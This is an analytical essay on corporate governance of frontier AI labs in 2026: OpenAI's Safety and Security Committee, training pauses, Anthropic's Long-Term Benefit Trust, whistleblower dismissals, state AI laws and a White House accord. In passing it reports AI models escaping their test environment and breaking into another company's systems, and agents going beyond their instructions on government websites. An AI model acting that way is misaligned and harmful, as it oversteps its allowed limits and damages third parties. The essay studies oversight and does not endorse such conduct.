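Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that many other times the committee delayed a model in practice by asking for more data before its final review. He reported no pushback.

This sworn testimony is the best available evidence against a strong chilling effect, because directors whom the 2023 defeat had frightened out of using their powers altogether would not have made those requests. It is weaker evidence of how far OpenAI's directors would go. Kolter's quoted remarks don't specify which models were delayed, why or for how long, and management may have readily agreed. The absence of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has asked only for things they could easily accept.

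OpenAI disclosed that in July 2026, models it was testing escaped their test environment and broke into another company's systems. Staff had noticed warning signs weeks earlier. Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether anyone had told the board's Safety and Security Committee about earlier failures, or whether the committee had any part in the decisions that preceded the break-in.

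The group also found no sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help its part-time directors oversee the business. Taylor testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so this may not be his full view of the Foundation's role. But the memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide any dispute with the PBC over what resources it reasonably needs. If the SSC lacks staff, its directors could demand them, but there is no public record that they have.

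### Why Christiano joined

Christiano has the expertise this kind of committee needs. At OpenAI, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training language models on people's judgments. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies whether AI systems might escape human control.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI may soon automate AI research, which could speed up progress so sharply that people permanently lose control. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these numbers were subjective. He didn't think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He listed slowing development among the steps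 a company could take.

A company that wanted only compliant directors would probably not have appointed someone who writes this, so his appointment counts against the simplest form of the claim that companies now select directors who won't confront management. *OpenAI Report Card* describes it as closer to a public-relations move, because it came amid an uproar over safety and about six weeks before the deadline for a second nonprofit-only director. Both can be true, and his vote on the SSC counts the same whatever OpenAI's motive. He is only an observer on the PBC's board. He asked people to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but too little of the SSC's own record is public for it to meet that standard yet.

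### Who stopped the work in 2026?

OpenAI held back its own work three times between July and September 2026:

- After the July incident it paused some training for two weeks, and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that it had never before paused development over safety.
- On 25 September it paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.
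- On 28 September it announced that it was withholding a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

The public accounts credit management and staff. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the new safeguards to the July incident and to early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached a "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's framework had committed the company to pausing at that level. Altman presented the response as the company keeping its word, writing "we always said we would take action" in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's new procedures also require internal teams to pause a run if they can't dismiss an automated alert within 30 minutes.

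GPT-6.1 Astra was the clearest case of a model held back from customers, which the SSC has the power to order. But Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) traced the decision to concerns researchers had raised. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The article doesn't mention the board or the SSC. The committee's only recorded role in these events is overseeing OpenAI's review of the July incident, which OpenAI (2026) announced at the time. The committee may have done more in private.

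If management chooses restraint, that doesn't show the board could have imposed it. A board's power matters when executives want to go ahead and directors want to stop, and nothing public suggests that this happened in 2026. Altman himself was calling for the industry to slow down. Executives may have held back partly because they expected the SSC to object, in which case the committee influenced them without having to intervene. Outsiders couldn't distinguish that from a decision executives would have made anyway unless they had a dated record of the SSC insisting on a delay that executives had argued against.

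The pauses count against the most pessimistic reading of 2023, that staff and investors will not tolerate any costly delay. OpenAI said that it "incurred great cost" and that the new controls would add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of its training, yet no public revolt followed. But employees and investors were accepting the delay and expense from Altman, whom they had rallied behind in 2023. A board that ordered the same pause over his objections would be asking them to side against him.

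### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic tried a different way to make its board independent. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. According to Stokel-Walker's description of the prospectus, the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Changing the structure requires substantial agreement among several parties.

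Anthropic's trust is more separate from the business than OpenAI's Foundation is. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and its wealth depends on the company. But OpenAI's rules are clearer about who can stop a release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no "explicit mandate" for Anthropic to defer to its board on such decisions. Anthropic's directors could presumably still give management an order or replace the chief executive, as most boards can. The trustees' power is less direct, since they choose the directors who would have to act.

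That distance could help in a crisis like OpenAI's. In 2023, OpenAI's employees only had to get a few directors to resign on terms that brought in a friendlier board. If Anthropic's staff forced out the four directors the trust appoints, the trustees could choose four more with the same views. Outside investors would also struggle to change the rules alone, because they can't reach a majority of general votes without the founders.

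The founders' votes would be much less reassuring in a dispute with the founders. Dario Amodei is a founder and the chief executive, so a board that tried to dismiss him might face the largest block of votes as well as a popular leader. Nothing in the trust stops employees from following him elsewhere or a rival from hiring them, as Microsoft offered to do in 2023. The share price would now react to the conflict within minutes, and every employee with shares would see it. I think Anthropic's design would protect the board better than OpenAI's did against investors acting alone, but probably not much better against staff and founders acting together.

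Much would depend on the trustees. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, which may have produced trustees who care about the mission but also makes their independence harder to judge.

There is no public record of the trust opposing Anthropic's management. In mid-August 2026, Axios reported, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. About two weeks later, it revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, according to Nolan (2026). Like OpenAI, Anthropic presented the pause as the company's own step, so it isn't evidence that the trust opposed management. The trustees may have had no reason to object, since the founders created the trust and say they share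 its aims. Until the trust and management disagree about something expensive, nobody can know whether four directors appointed by the trust would vote against management.

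## Does the episode strengthen the case for outside regulation and whistleblower protection?

Toner and McCauley, two of the directors who tried to remove Altman in 2023, argued in The Economist six months later that companies building advanced AI need outside regulation, however good their boards are.

### The directors' argument

The reasoning in Toner and McCauley (2024), *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, has four steps, the third of them implicit:

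1. OpenAI was a favourable test of self-governance, because a charity with a public mission controlled it.
2. The test failed. They write that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".
3. Other AI companies face the same incentives, mostly with weaker protection against them.
4. Governments must therefore start building effective rules now.

They also cited Altman's reappointment to the board and the departure of senior safety staff, both of which followed his return. But Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024) quotes their warning that badly designed laws could burden smaller companies and so hinder competition and innovation. They told policymakers to act independently of the leading AI companies and to watch for "regulatory 'moats'" that protect the firms already ahead.

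Toner was more specific that September, when she appeared before a US Senate subcommittee. In Toner (2024), *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, she said her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". At some companies, she said, the launch date decides how much safety work gets done, when a safety standard ought to decide the launch date. She asked Congress to:

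- make developers of high-stakes AI disclose their safety tests, risk management and real-world incidents
- require outside audits of some systems, and license the auditors
- protect employees who raise safety concerns that existing whistleblower law doesn't cover
- clarify who is liable when AI causes harm.

### Does one failure show that self-governance fails?

The second step is the weakest. Taylor and Summers rejected the account of events it relies on, and even on Toner and McCauley's account, profit was only part of why the board lost. The directors also prepared badly. They never tried to hold back a dangerous model.

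OpenAI was also probably not such a favourable test, because its staff and Microsoft had so much leverage. A board in a stronger position might have done better. But Toner's testimony describes pressures that any leading AI company faces. Such a company needs billions of dollars for data centres and competes fiercely for researchers who want to work wherever the newest systems are. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Developments in the Law* chapter on amoral drift goes further, arguing that corporate governance tools "have failed, and will continue to fail" at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. That is a confident forecast to base on two companies, especially as Anthropic has not yet had a public fight between its board and its management.

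A better argument for outside rules, which doesn't depend on the events of 2023, is that a board can stop only its own company. If rivals carry on, the company loses money and staff while the danger remains, so directors who foresee this have a defensible reason not to stop. Improving one company's board can't fix that, but a rule that binds every company might. The failed removal supports the more modest claim that the public shouldn't rely on boards alone.

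### From defending Altman to asking for rules

In 2023, OpenAI's employees used their leverage to defeat the board. Within six months, some former employees were trying to lift the company's restrictions on what they could say.

In May 2024 Vox reported on the agreement OpenAI gave departing staff to sign. The agreement, as quoted by Willison (2024), barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

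*OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* records Altman's reply that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision but should have. Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) that within a week OpenAI was releasing most former employees from the ban on criticism and had promised not to cancel their equity. Press coverage brought about these changes, and the law had offered Kokotajlo little protection.

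In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics through their equity
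- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to retaliate against people who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The second commitment would help directors as much as employees. Sutskever gave the 2023 board his evidence even though he feared Altman, but a less determined executive might have kept quiet.

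The next large appeal had management's support. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. It says every company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The site lists 1,171 signatories from several companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to a later letter by three former colleagues, 394 of them are OpenAI employees. Huxiu reported in *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, objected the same day.

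The petition shows that many employees will publicly support slowing down if everyone slows down together, but not that they would support a board that slowed only their own company or was in conflict with Altman.

### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around 1 October 2026. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details. Early reports, such as Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), suggested some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

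The researchers deny wrongdoing. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, they give these accounts:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He says he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing.
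- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning readable by humans. He says senior people supported this, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She says she asked for the access to end, IT staff failed to remove it, and she reported within minutes that she had opened a sensitive message by accident.

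All three also deny leaking a story about OpenAI's research to the press.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company is entitled to dismiss people for mishandling secrets, and safety researchers handle some of its most dangerous ones. But OpenAI has published no evidence, and Balesni thinks it dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. It is easier to accept the researchers' more general complaint that staff will probably tell an outside evaluator less if they don't know what they are allowed to say. That matters to the SSC, one of the bodies the researchers wrote to, because it needs sources other than management.

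Sayidali and colleagues describe a similar dispute from January 2026, when OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. They point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation, and that everyone still at the company can see this.

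### What the states have required

New York, California and Illinois have passed laws that deal with parts of this issue. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the New York law and compares it with the other two. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) covers Illinois's audit requirement, the first by any state for large developers of the most advanced models.

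| Law | Takes effect | Main duties | What a board could not provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Rights for employees that the company can't withdraw |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
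| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar disclosures, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | An outside check that directors can't cancel |

A board could adopt most of these duties as company policy, but a later board could drop them. The laws also get information to officials whether or not directors ask for it. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) says OpenAI disclosed the July break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks. California's law was in force by then, but it has companies report incidents to a state office rather than to the public, so OpenAI's silence doesn't show that it broke the law.

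The duties in the table produce information but don't give officials the power to halt a release, which the SSC has. A $1 million fine is also small for the companies covered by New York's law, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

Late amendments to SB 53 reduced the number of employees its whistleblower provisions protect, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The provisions mainly cover staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. The three dismissed researchers might qualify, but the law protects reports to the authorities and to people inside the company who can act on them. It probably doesn't cover conversations with a private evaluator such as METR, even if everything Korbak says is true.

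### The White House accord and Congress

At the federal level, companies have so far made promises. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three and makes sure problems get fixed.

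This is a sensible design for oversight, and its fourth layer could correct one of the old board's main problems, its reliance on what Altman told it. But the accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start". If management ignored the board committee, the accord would give directors no new way to make it comply. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers two days after its president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord, and Koch treats the timing as proof that self-policing fails. The timing doesn't prove that while the reasons for the dismissals remain in dispute, but it does show how little the accord offers employees.

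Federal whistleblower protection for AI workers was still a proposal when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026, and there is no report that Congress has passed it since. Broader bills are also pending. A bipartisan House bill from July would require audits and transparency reports, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). A Senate draft would go much further by imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

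The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, as would a House draft that Roll Call described in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Depending on the final wording, employees in California could lose their current protection before Congress provides anything as good.

### Objections to outside rules

In 2026 OpenAI voluntarily withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and Altman said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for withholding the model but argues that no private company should make that decision. Some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic, and competitors further behind have even more reason to release whatever they have. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are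 safe enough to release.

This argument would hold even if OpenAI had an excellent board, because the people a dangerous model could harm have no say in choosing the directors. It supports a legal minimum more clearly than handing the whole decision to officials. Under a minimum, a company that was more worried than the government could still hold its model back.

Another objection is that officials know much less than the companies. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* argues that lawmakers without expertise turn to the firms they mean to regulate, and end up with rules that protect those firms from competition. Toner and McCauley had the same worry. Huxiu reported that some critics suspected the companies that backed *Pacing the Frontier* of wanting to change the rules because they were losing their lead. Revenue thresholds like New York's help because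 they spare small competitors. Part-time directors also know less than management, and disclosure, audits and protected whistleblowers would make both directors and officials less dependent on what management chooses to tell them.

Rules might also slow American companies while Chinese ones catch up. Toner told the Senate in 2024 that China was far from overtaking the United States, but that judgement is now two years old. How much a rule would slow companies depends on what it requires. Publishing a safety framework takes little time, while waiting for approval before each release could take weeks. The petition calls for an international effort, which removes the disadvantage only if China takes part.

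Finally, a badly run board may be a reason to fix boards. City Journal mocks the directors who "couldn't run a single company, let alone steward the human race", and warns against central planners who claim the power to save the world. But distrust of small groups with great power applies equally to a chief executive whom nobody can overrule. In Lawfare, Caputo argued more constructively that anyone who favours self-regulation must learn from the nonprofit board's failure and do more to shield safety staff from commercial pressure and the ordinary chain of command. Companies should do this anyway, but it wouldn't help a board whose company loses customers and researchers to a less careful rival.

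### Can law make boards stronger?

A law can give directors things they lacked in 2023, though most of these objections treat boards and regulation as alternatives. SB 53 already does this in a small way by requiring large developers to let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company, and to share those reports at least once a quarter with all directors except any named in them. Congress could also make the accord's fourth layer a legal duty, so that auditors had to report to independent directors and management couldn't filter their findings.

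Law could also give directors leverage. The 2023 board asked employees to trust its private judgement about Altman. If the law had required OpenAI to follow a published review process, and Altman had misrepresented the need for a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, as alleged, the directors could have told staff and Microsoft about a possible legal violation. That would have been easier to explain over a weekend than a pattern of small deceptions.

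The largest gain would come from rules that apply to every company. Tallarita argued that a company's constitution doesn't bind employees who leave for a competitor. A law would bind the competitor too. If Microsoft had faced the same limits on releasing a dangerous model, its 2023 offer to hire OpenAI's staff would have been less of a threat to a board trying to enforce those limits. The staff could not have escaped them by moving.

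That would help directors only in disputes about conduct the law covers. None of the three state laws makes it easier to dismiss a popular chief executive whom directors have stopped trusting, and employees could still leave with him.
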